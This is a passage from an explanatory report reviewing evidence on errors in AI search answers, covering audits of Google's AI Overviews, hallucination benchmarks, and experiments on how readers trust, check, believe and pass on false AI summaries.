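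The gap between 20% and 9% is harder to explain, because the two audits differed in too many ways to show whether AI Overviews are more accurate than assistants. The EBU tested assistants on news in mid-2025, while Oumi's later round tested AI Overviews on settled facts in early 2026. News is harder to get right, and the EBU tested older models. Its journalists could also object to any misleading detail in an answer, whereas SimpleQA asks for one specific fact.

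All three support premise 1. Even the most favourable figure, the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicted, would mean about one contradicted claim in every three Overviews if the errors were spread evenly. Some of these contradictions come from live data or trivial differences, and others could mislead someone. The audits don't show how many would matter to a reader.

### Wrong answers per hour

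The New York Times article also included an estimate by Oumi that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is simple. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, a year has 8,760 hours, and roughly one answer in ten is wrong:

5,000,000,000,000 × 0.10 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 57 million an hour.

This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. In the sample of trending queries, only 13.7% did. Using that share and the error rate of 9% from February 2026 gives a much lower figure:

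5,000,000,000,000 × 0.137 × 0.09 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 7 million an hour.

The second estimate is more realistic but, like the first, it is a calculation rather than a measurement. Its three numbers come from different populations. The 5 trillion covers all of Google's searches. The 13.7% comes from trending queries sent from one place in the United States, roughly half of them about sport, and it rises to 16.0% if each distinct query has equal weight. The 9% comes from trivia questions that OpenAI had selected for difficulty. Nobody has measured how often AI Overviews are wrong on a random sample of real searches. If the true error rate were 2%, the estimate would be about 1.6 million an hour.

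The estimates also count wrong answers, not the people misled by them. Google handles so many searches that even a 0.1% error rate would mean about 78,000 wrong answers an hour, so the total is a poor guide to how reliable any one answer is.

### What hallucination benchmarks measure

Audits of finished products are slow, and the products often change before the results appear. Developers and testing companies therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they can run on each new model. The main hallucination benchmarks test different abilities, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

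AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures a model's factual knowledge and whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. The test uses difficult questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of grading, with a modest penalty for errors.

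In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave many more wrong ones than Gemini. The published scores imply roughly the following results:

| Share of questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
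| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | 36% | 10% |

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, rather than among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, although it was wrong on only about 5% of the questions. The figures above imply a rate of about 69% (22 out of 32) for Fable 5.1, which doesn't mean that 69% of its answers were false.

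A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful, either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A 1% rate means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it almost always declined or gave a partly correct one.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and only four of 40 models had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leading score was 33 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and 44 in September. The current leading score of 54 comes from a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version than they did before,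 so the underlying improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

These gains are more relevant to assistants that answer from memory than to AI search. Google's FACTS benchmark tests both situations, along with two others. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for models that were new in late 2025:

| What the model works from | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
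|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Memory | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

All three did better with web search than from memory, and worse with images than with web search or a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers concludes from Gemini's overall score of 68.8% that even the best model "gets facts wrong roughly one-third of the time". But that score is the average of the four parts, so the poor result on images pulls it down. Questions that a model declined to answer can also lower its score. The four parts also use different tasks, so the gap between the memory and search scores doesn't precisely measure how much searching helps.

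The closest measure of how often AI summaries contain hallucinations is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. Each model summarises a set of documents, and a detection program checks whether each summary agrees with its document. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces a May 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, in which the program flagged 10.4% of summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced both.

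These rates are not comparable with earlier ones from the same leaderboard. Vectara replaced its original documents with a larger and more difficult set because the old ones were no longer useful for assessing the best models. A jump in a model family's rate may therefore be due to the harder documents.

The detection program is another source of error. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers acknowledge that existing detectors have limitations and propose a method called FaithJudge. This method shows a language model examples of hallucinations labelled by people, then asks it to assess new summaries. They report that this substantially improves automatic checking, but the result still depends on a model's judgement.

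A benchmark score also applies to a particular model, which may not be the one used in a public product. Search companies need answers within a second or two and at low cost, so they may use a smaller model than the top-ranked one. The Decoder notes that Google Search was probably running a less capable "Flash" version of Gemini 3 at the time of Oumi's second test. It also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. An improvement that large may have little effect on AI Overviews, because Google may not use the improved model for them and many of their errors come from the pages they retrieve.

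## Whether readers trust the answers and check them

An error in an AI answer misleads only the readers who fail to catch it. Premise 2 is that readers seldom notice errors or check for them. Trust is a poor predictor of what someone will do with a particular answer, so the trust surveys that people often cite are weak evidence for this premise.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle false answers from AI. They distinguish suspicion (which they call skepticism) from checking and from reliance. With trust, that makes four things that headlines often treat as one:

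- Trust is a general attitude, such as the belief that chatbots are usually right.
- Suspicion is the thought that a particular answer may be wrong.
- Checking means comparing that answer with another source. Someone can try to check an answer and still miss the error.
- Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

People who distrust AI in general may still rely on a particular answer without checking it. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI. An hour later she searches for a pharmacy's closing time, reads "8 p.m." in an AI Overview and sets out at 7:30 without checking, because nothing made her suspect the answer. If the pharmacy closes at 7, she has been misled despite her distrust. Her decision may still have been sensible, since such answers are usually right and a wasted walk is a minor inconvenience. A man who trusts AI far more might check a medicine's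 dose three times because his daughter is going to take it.

People can also doubt an answer without acting on their doubts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that inserted plausible falsehoods into its replies. Participants who relied on it heavily tended to paste in whole paragraphs, and sometimes hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

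Overreliance means acting on an AI answer when it is wrong. Readers could avoid this by distrusting every answer, but then they wouldn't benefit from the correct ones. Researchers therefore usually recommend calibrated trust, which means trusting an answer more when it is more likely to be right.

### When a reliable assistant starts giving false answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when an AI assistant that has been helpful becomes unreliable. Their analysis covers 917 crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, who answered 8,253 questions. Each person completed three rounds in random order, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three YouTube videos and three questions, such as what the thieves dropped. Participants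 typed their answers and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

The researchers randomly assigned people either short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes). Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask a chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about them. A third group had the same chatbot, which was helpful for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers and never hedge. About nine in ten of its answers in that round were wrong.

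Everyone could use or ignore the videos and the chatbot. The researchers logged what each person watched, and counted a segment as watched if the person had seen more than half of the part that contained the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for long videos. Some figures are calculated from differences given in the paper.

| Long videos | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
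|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving false answers | 81% | about 20% |

The results for short videos were similar. Among people who hadn't watched the segment, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points and the false one lowered it by about 29.

Skipping the videos was reasonable at first. People who had the helpful assistant and didn't watch the segment were almost as accurate as people who watched it without an assistant. The assistant also saved time, up to 37% in the last round with long videos. When its answers became false, people who skipped the videos scored far below the 50% accuracy that people without an assistant achieved through partial viewing, prior knowledge or guesswork.

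That comparison is not entirely fair, because participants chose whether to watch. Someone without an assistant might skip a video because they already knew the answer. Someone who became suspicious of the false assistant might watch the segment, leaving less suspicious people in the group that didn't watch. Still, even when the researchers analysed all the participants together, the false assistant reduced accuracy more than any other factor they examined.

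Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. It was slightly lower when people hadn't watched the segment, but having an assistant made almost no difference. In the last round, people who hadn't watched the segment and had the false assistant gave wrong answers about four times out of five, yet they felt nearly as sure as everyone else.

Some participants did become suspicious. The paper's logs show that in the last round, people who had asked the assistant first went on to watch the relevant segment for 15% of questions about short videos when the assistant was helpful and 27% when it was giving false answers. For long videos, the rates were 14% and 20%. With the false assistant, they opened the right video but missed the segment for another 4% of questions about short videos and 7% about long ones, which may have been failed attempts to check. For the remaining seven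 in ten questions, they went straight from the assistant to their answer.

Ordinary errors are much rarer than these deliberate ones: the helpful assistant was wrong in 3% to 16% of its answers, depending on the round and the length of the videos. The fall in accuracy shows what can happen when a trusted tool fails badly, not how much harm everyday errors do. It is unclear whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of everyday errors. Several wrong answers in a row give people more chances to become suspicious than one among twenty, but the researchers designed these falsehoods to be believable, while some everyday errors are absurd.

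### An unplanned error and an invented link

People can also miss an error that nobody planned. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for an imaginary delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

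On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate. Across all five pairs, people took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with ordinary search. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last pair because they knew the model often gave its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

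Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 30 asked it only one question about the last pair. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer and seven a right one, and all 30 chose accordingly. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked for it again, even though the figure was oddly small for such a large car. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

This is strong evidence that people can miss an error they had the means to question. But the model is old, and the tool answered from memory without linking to web pages. Current AI search usually provides links, which make checking easier.

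Links can make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The text answered nine questions, such as whether increased gun control would lead to more or less crime. Participants rated whether it seemed accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Adding links to an AI answer raised their trust in it and their willingness to share it. The increase was the same for broken or invented links as for valid ones.

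Other cues unrelated to accuracy affected trust. The researchers showed some people a made-up figure for the share of users who had found an answer helpful. People trusted the answer more when this figure was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%.

The experiment measured trust rather than overreliance, since the text was the same whether or not the links worked, and nobody had to act on it. The effect of links was statistically significant for the questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, which included vaccines and climate change. On average, people trusted the same text less when they believed AI had written it, although one of the researchers' statistical checks did not confirm this difference.

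Participants who saw an AI answer with links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw one without links. But people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating them, so a click can be a sign of trust as well as doubt.

### Clicks in ordinary searches

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the best evidence on behaviour outside a laboratory. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen paid US desktop users to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks. For some of these users, selected at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure.

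The main comparison covers 70,132 searches by 770 people. The table shows what happened in the about 42% of searches where an Overview appeared, or would have appeared without the extension.

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites, excluding adverts, by 38%, a figure the researchers later revised to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike in searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the drop. Almost all of the drop came from searches in which the Overview was at the top of the page. People whose Overviews were removed were just as satisfied with their searches.

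People can check AI Overviews at the source, as Google has argued in a legal dispute (according to The Decoder), but few seem to do so through the links provided. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the searches in the left-hand column, people clicked such a link about three times in every 100 searches.

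Even so, fewer clicks don't necessarily mean misplaced trust. Before AI Overviews existed, people mostly clicked on a result to find an answer rather than to check one. Someone who reads the correct number of grams in an ounce at the top of the page has no reason to open a website. In this experiment, more than half of the searches ended without a click even when the extension had removed the Overview. People can also check an answer without clicking, by comparing it with the short extracts under the other results or with what they already know.

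Agarwal and Sen recorded what people clicked on but didn't assess whether the Overviews were right, so their study can't show whether trust was misplaced. Researchers would have to compare clicks after correct and incorrect Overviews. If people opened more websites when the Overview was wrong, much of the drop in clicks could be harmless. If they clicked equally often either way, their trust would not depend on the Overview's accuracy.

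In 72% of the experiment's searches with an Overview, people didn't open any of the pages in the results, including the ones the Overview cited. In those searches, they could have noticed an error in the Overview only from the search page, from their own knowledge or by looking elsewhere later.

### What people tell pollsters

In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of US adults who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covered six countries, found that half of the people who had come across AI search answers trusted them.

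People also read summaries they don't trust. In February 2026, 60% of US adults, and 72% of those under 30, said they read AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). Even if every adult had seen such a summary, the 53% who had at least some trust in them would be fewer than the 60% who read them. The comparison is rough, because the surveys were six months apart and trust may have risen in between, but it suggests that the woman looking for a pharmacy is not unusual.

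The public also trusts chatbots less than their users do. Press Gazette reported that a fifth of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the survey's authors, said that trust in news from chatbots was much higher among people who used them for news. The survey can't show whether good experiences increased these people's trust or whether people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to use them.

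In the same survey, which covered 27 countries and territories, only 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Ross Arguedas explained that the figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news. If about 10% do, then roughly two in five of them often click through, which is more than The Decoder's summary of "almost nobody" suggests. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify facts or check the source, with about 44% giving each reason.

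People's own accounts probably overstate how much they check. Ross Arguedas warned that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. In the 2025 report, a third of people said they consistently clicked on the links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which people seldom clicked on such links, although the two studies covered different people at different times.

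Survey evidence suggests that many workers don't routinely check AI output, even when a mistake could have serious consequences. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Some lawyers have done the same with court filings. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database includes only errors that someone noticed, so it doesn't show how many went undetected or how many lawyers check their filings.

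### What happens to trust when people notice an error

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people in December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. They asked mostly open questions about ChatGPT and similar tools. About two thirds of the people who used such tools had noticed a hallucination, and another 14% weren't sure. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

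The 49% could have reported unchanged trust for several reasons other than indifference to errors. Some participants had been sceptical from the start, so an error only confirmed what they expected. Others used chatbots for tasks in which a false statement did little harm, such as shortening their own writing. The figures also seem to include people who had never knowingly encountered a hallucination. Some of those who reported a significant loss of trust apparently lost it during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One of them had been using ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

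Some participants trusted answers less when more was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70% to 80% trust when the information had to be correct. It's sensible to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check an answer, but this isn't calibrated trust, because the stakes don't affect how likely the answer is to be true.

The survey can't show how common these reactions are more widely, because the researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and two thirds were women. Participants could also report only the errors they had noticed. Among those who had experienced hallucinations, 58% said they had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Fluent, plausible errors would be harder to recognise that way.

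This makes it hard to learn from experience how much to trust the answers. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the person notices two of the errors. The chatbot will seem 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate, so even someone who adjusts their trust perfectly to what they have noticed will trust it too much. The car experiment fits this pattern, because the people who used the AI tool rated it about as reliable as the others rated ordinary search, although it had given many of them a wrong answer.

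### When readers blame the publisher

A reader who notices an error in an AI answer may blame the news organisation it cites. The answer alone often doesn't show whether the original article was wrong or the AI system misstated it. According to the EBU's press release for its 2025 study of AI assistants, separate BBC research found that people who see errors in AI news summaries blame news providers as well as AI developers, even when the assistant made the mistake.

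This gives publishers a reason to care about errors they didn't make and can't correct. The problem is worse when the attribution is doubtful, as it often was with Gemini in the EBU test. However, people who blame a news organisation in a survey may not go on to read or trust it less. Some of the blame will also be fair, because AI systems repeat errors from the articles they cite.

An answer is linked even more closely to an organisation when it comes from a company's or public body's own chatbot. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

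### What researchers have not measured

Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how people treat chatbots like Air Canada's in real use, so they drew on 18 studies of related situations, such as AI search, quizzes and medical questions. According to their table, all 18 examined whether people relied on the answers, but only six examined whether they checked them and only two whether they were suspicious of them. Researchers have usually inferred suspicion from a change in people's decisions rather than measuring it.

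This leaves the reasons for overreliance unclear. A person who acts on a false answer may never have suspected it, may have suspected it but not bothered to check, or may have checked and missed the error. Each case needs a different remedy. A cue that makes people suspicious won't help those who already have doubts but find checking too much work. An easy link to the source might help them, but not people who see no reason to click it. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers separately measure suspicion, attempts to check, successful checks and reliance.

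None of the 18 studies varied the subject of the answers to see whether people are more careful with answers on riskier subjects. A study that uses only medical questions can't show that people check medical answers more than film reviews. This matters for premise 2 because errors do less harm if people mostly check the answers that could hurt them. It is also unclear whether people examine answers from an organisation's chatbot less closely than ordinary search results or other sources.

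## What false summaries do to belief, and how they spread

The Alaskan hunter who read the wrong opening date for snipe season in an AI Overview believed it and acted on it by shooting three birds. She could also have told a friend the date. An error can stop at any of these steps. Some readers doubt a false statement, some believe it but never have a reason to use it, and some use it without telling anyone.

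Researchers know most about how people read AI answers, less about whether people believe them, and least about how people pass errors on. Audits have measured how often AI answers contain errors, and browsing records show that people rarely look further. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US users, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. Experiments have tested what people believe and what they say they intend to do, usually with errors or slants that the researchers planted. Evidence of how errors spread from person to person comes mostly from individual cases.

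### Becoming surer of something false

A false statement can change a belief without reversing it. For example, someone who was fairly sure that a claim was false may end up undecided. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) had people rate their belief on a slider before and after they read an AI response, to capture shifts that a count of people who changed sides would miss.

False claims from an AI assistant can shift people's beliefs substantially. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with an AI assistant. When an otherwise helpful assistant made a false claim, people's confidence moved about 46 percentage points towards it, compared with about 23 points when the assistant's record was mixed. True claims were not significantly more persuasive than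 false ones.

The researchers chose questions that people often got wrong and felt unsure about, so participants had little reason to resist changing their minds. The shifts would probably be smaller on subjects people know well. But people often use AI search because they don't know the answer, so the questions partly reflect real use.

### Slanted summaries on a search page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries using mock pages of search results. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults each saw a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

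Some participants saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the results on the page, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk.

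The table shows how far the summaries moved these ratings on six-point scales, compared with no summary. A plus sign means a shift toward the benefit summary, and a minus sign means a shift toward the harm summary.

| Rating | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

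The researchers directly compared summaries that warned with summaries that praised and found no significant difference in how persuasive they were.

A summary's placement mattered less than its presence. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms, at about a quarter of a point. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

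People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. Benefit summaries had a larger effect on their attitudes and intentions, and harm summaries had a larger effect on their intentions and policy support. The effect of harm summaries on attitudes didn't depend on trust. Sim, Eiger and Kohno, by contrast, found that people who trusted AI less were not significantly less likely to be misled about a road sign. The difference may be that people consider the source when they read an argument, but not when they read an incidental detail.

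This experiment tested the effect of framing rather than of false claims. Some of the pages contained false information, and the researchers afterwards told the participants who had seen it. But the summaries added no claims to those in the search results, so the group without a summary had access to the same information. The shifts therefore show the effect of selecting and condensing one side, but not how much more or less a false summary would persuade than a true one.

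The experiment also can't show how slanted real AI Overviews are, because GPT-4o was following instructions to be one-sided. Participants couldn't click on the results. They gave their ratings right after seeing the page, so the effect might have faded by the next day.

### Misleading summaries and misleading conversations

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short unrelated task, one group did nothing further, while the others either read a GPT-4o summary of the article or discussed the article with GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o mix false points with true ones for half of the people who used it, but not for the other half.

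Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had, and the other five were the planted falsehoods. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly remembered the most falsehoods, correctly remembered the fewest real points, and were the least confident in their memories.

The result for misleading summaries is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that these summaries also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. This makes it weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless, especially since Sim, Eiger and Kohno found a gap of almost 39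 percentage points with a much larger sample.

It is unclear why conversations had a stronger effect. A chatbot may repeat a false point several times, and people may pay more attention when they have to reply. The group's earlier paper, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), simulated interviews with witnesses to a crime. People interviewed by a chatbot that asked misleading questions formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview.

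Misremembering an article is also different from believing a falsehood. One person might wrongly recall that the article gave a certain figure for shoplifting but doubt the figure. Another might believe the figure but forget where it came from. The questions in *Slip Through the Chat* would detect only the first person's error.

Some evidence suggests that corrections work. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for a conspiracy theory, which increased participants' belief in it. They then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. However, people who read a false AI Overview normally get no such correction.

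### From a changed review to a purchase

The most widely reported evidence on how AI summaries affect what people do comes from product reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some read the original customer reviews and others read AI summaries of them. According to Live Science, people said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review.

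The paper describes people as 32% more likely to buy after a summary, but that figure is the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, 83.7% is about 60% higher than 52.3%.

The gap also applies only to summaries that drastically changed a review's framing. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers recruited 70 people and chose extreme examples of such changes. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues specified that the AI had wrongly made neutral or negative reviews positive. The experiment shows that such a change can affect people's decisions, but not that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

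Changes of this kind were uncommon. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a breakdown for four models that summarised Amazon reviews. About 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If each of these raised the share of people willing to buy by 31 points, and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase across all summaries would be

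0.04 × 31 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

Even that could be too high, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which might put buyers off. This change affected 6% to 7% of summaries by three models and 21% of those by the fourth. But two models the researchers tested later changed the tone of more than a quarter of the Amazon reviews, so the 4% may not hold for them.

The study also measured stated intentions rather than actual purchases. Participants risked no money by saying yes, and more than half said they would buy a product after reading a neutral or negative review of it. The misleading summaries raised the amount people said they would pay by only 4.5%. That question was hypothetical too, but the result suggests a smaller effect than the headline figures do.

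Measuring real purchases requires an experiment on a working sales site. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes one on a car-sales platform in Asia, where the average vehicle costs about $62,000. For nine months from November 2024, the researchers varied whether shoppers saw a review summary, how it presented the reviews and what label it had. Shoppers go from a product page to a consultation with a dealer and then to a purchase, so researchers can measure interest and buying separately. A similar experiment could test summaries with different error rates, although it would be hard to justify knowingly showing customers false summaries.

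### What the 60% hallucination rate counts

The product-review study also became known for a 60% hallucination rate, which UC San Diego's account shows came from a separate test about political news. Live Science wrongly reported that the AI hallucinated this often when asked about the products.

In that test, models had to judge from memory whether descriptions of news events were true or false. The researchers collected the news after April 2025, when all the models' training data had ended, and made a negated version of each item. For example, the negated version of "The minister resigned" would be "The minister did not resign."

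The earlier version of the paper gives results for three small models:

| Share of news items judged wrongly | Real items | Negated items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini | 91% | 2% |

The average error for the real items is 60.33%, the same as the published paper's hallucination rate. If that is how the researchers calculated it, the "hallucinations" are true news items that the models rejected as false. Phi-3-mini labelled almost everything false, which raised the average considerably. The average error for the negated items was about 29%.

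The 60% therefore measures small models' guesses about events they could not have learned about. It isn't an error rate for review summaries, where the model is given the text, or for AI search, which can fetch recent news. Multiplying it by the effect on buying would combine results from unrelated tests.

### One system, many readers

An AI error can spread beyond the original answer once people believe or repeat it. It can also reach many people without anyone repeating it, because one system may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question.

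The snipe case is a very small example of this. The wildlife officer's own documented search produced an answer similar to the hunter's. Other hunters in Kodiak probably saw the same date, but nobody knows how many did or whether they went hunting early.

People often check a doubtful claim by asking someone else, and this kind of spread also makes that check less reliable. If two hunters compare dates and both got theirs from Google, their agreement will seem like confirmation even though they relied on the same source. But AI answers vary from one search to the next, so an error in an AI Overview may reach people less uniformly than a misprint in a newspaper.

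*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports evidence that AI answers can give readers more information in common. The experiment included 37,561 readers of The Washington Post, some of whom saw an AI answer above the newspaper's search results in late 2024. Shared information is often a benefit, but a wrong answer would likewise give readers a shared error. The experiment was not designed to detect this.

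### Errors that people repeat as their own

Errors also spread when people repeat them. After Grok wrongly placed AFP's photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, people accused the French politician Aymeric Caron, who had posted it, of spreading disinformation. Grok's answer and the accusation are documented, but AFP's account doesn't establish how many of Caron's accusers had asked Grok themselves, how many had picked up the claim from other users, or how many people believed the accusation. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the error misled a wider audience.

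AI errors are easier to trace in court filings. A lawyer who submits a case invented by a chatbot signs the filing, and the judge or the opposing side can find that the case doesn't exist. The public database of such incidents shows that professionals pass on AI errors under their own names. But it includes only errors that someone caught, so it provides little evidence that they misled the courts.

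A person who repeats an AI error often leaves out where it came from, which makes its spread hard to trace. A false date in a family's group chat looks the same whether it came from an AI Overview, an old web page or someone's faulty memory. Leaving out the source may not make the error more convincing, since Sim, Eiger and Kohno found that people were about equally misled whether they thought an AI or a person had written a summary.

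Few experiments have studied this step. Li and Aral found that links made people more willing to share an AI answer, but people who say they would share something may not do it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) examined how people influence one another. Participants rated a statement about a topic such as immigration or inflation, saw how three others had rated it and why, and then rated it again. In some groups, one of the three was a bot that always gave the correct rating. Such bots can make a group's beliefs more accurate. A bot that was always wrong might have the opposite effect, but this experiment didn't include one.

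### Errors that return through the web

An AI error can also end up on a web page, where another AI system finds it and repeats it. To document this loop, an investigator would need the original AI answer, a later page that copied its error, and then a later AI answer that cited the page. The error would also have to be distinctive, because if an AI answer and a blog give the same wrong opening year for a museum, both may have copied an older page.

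The fictional oil-storage company in Texas comes close to a complete example of one AI system repeating another's error. Google's AI Overview is well documented as having repeated a claim from the company's website, but there is less evidence that the claim originated with an AI system. The site appeared to come from an AI website builder, but the person who set it up could have written the false claims. If that person instead asked the AI to write them, they were a deliberate deception rather than an AI error.

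The experiment in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week also shows a falsehood passing from a web page to AI answers. The researchers had made up the concept, so the tools could hardly have got it from anywhere else. But that falsehood did not start with an AI system. Court filings show that people do put AI errors into public documents. Both steps therefore happen, but there is only indirect evidence that a single error has gone from an AI answer into a public document and then into another AI answer.

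If websites copy an error from an AI answer, the error could become harder to detect. Suppose an AI answer gives the wrong year for a museum's opening and five websites copy it. A search system that later compares pages will find five that agree, with no sign that they share one origin. Correcting the original answer would not change those five pages.

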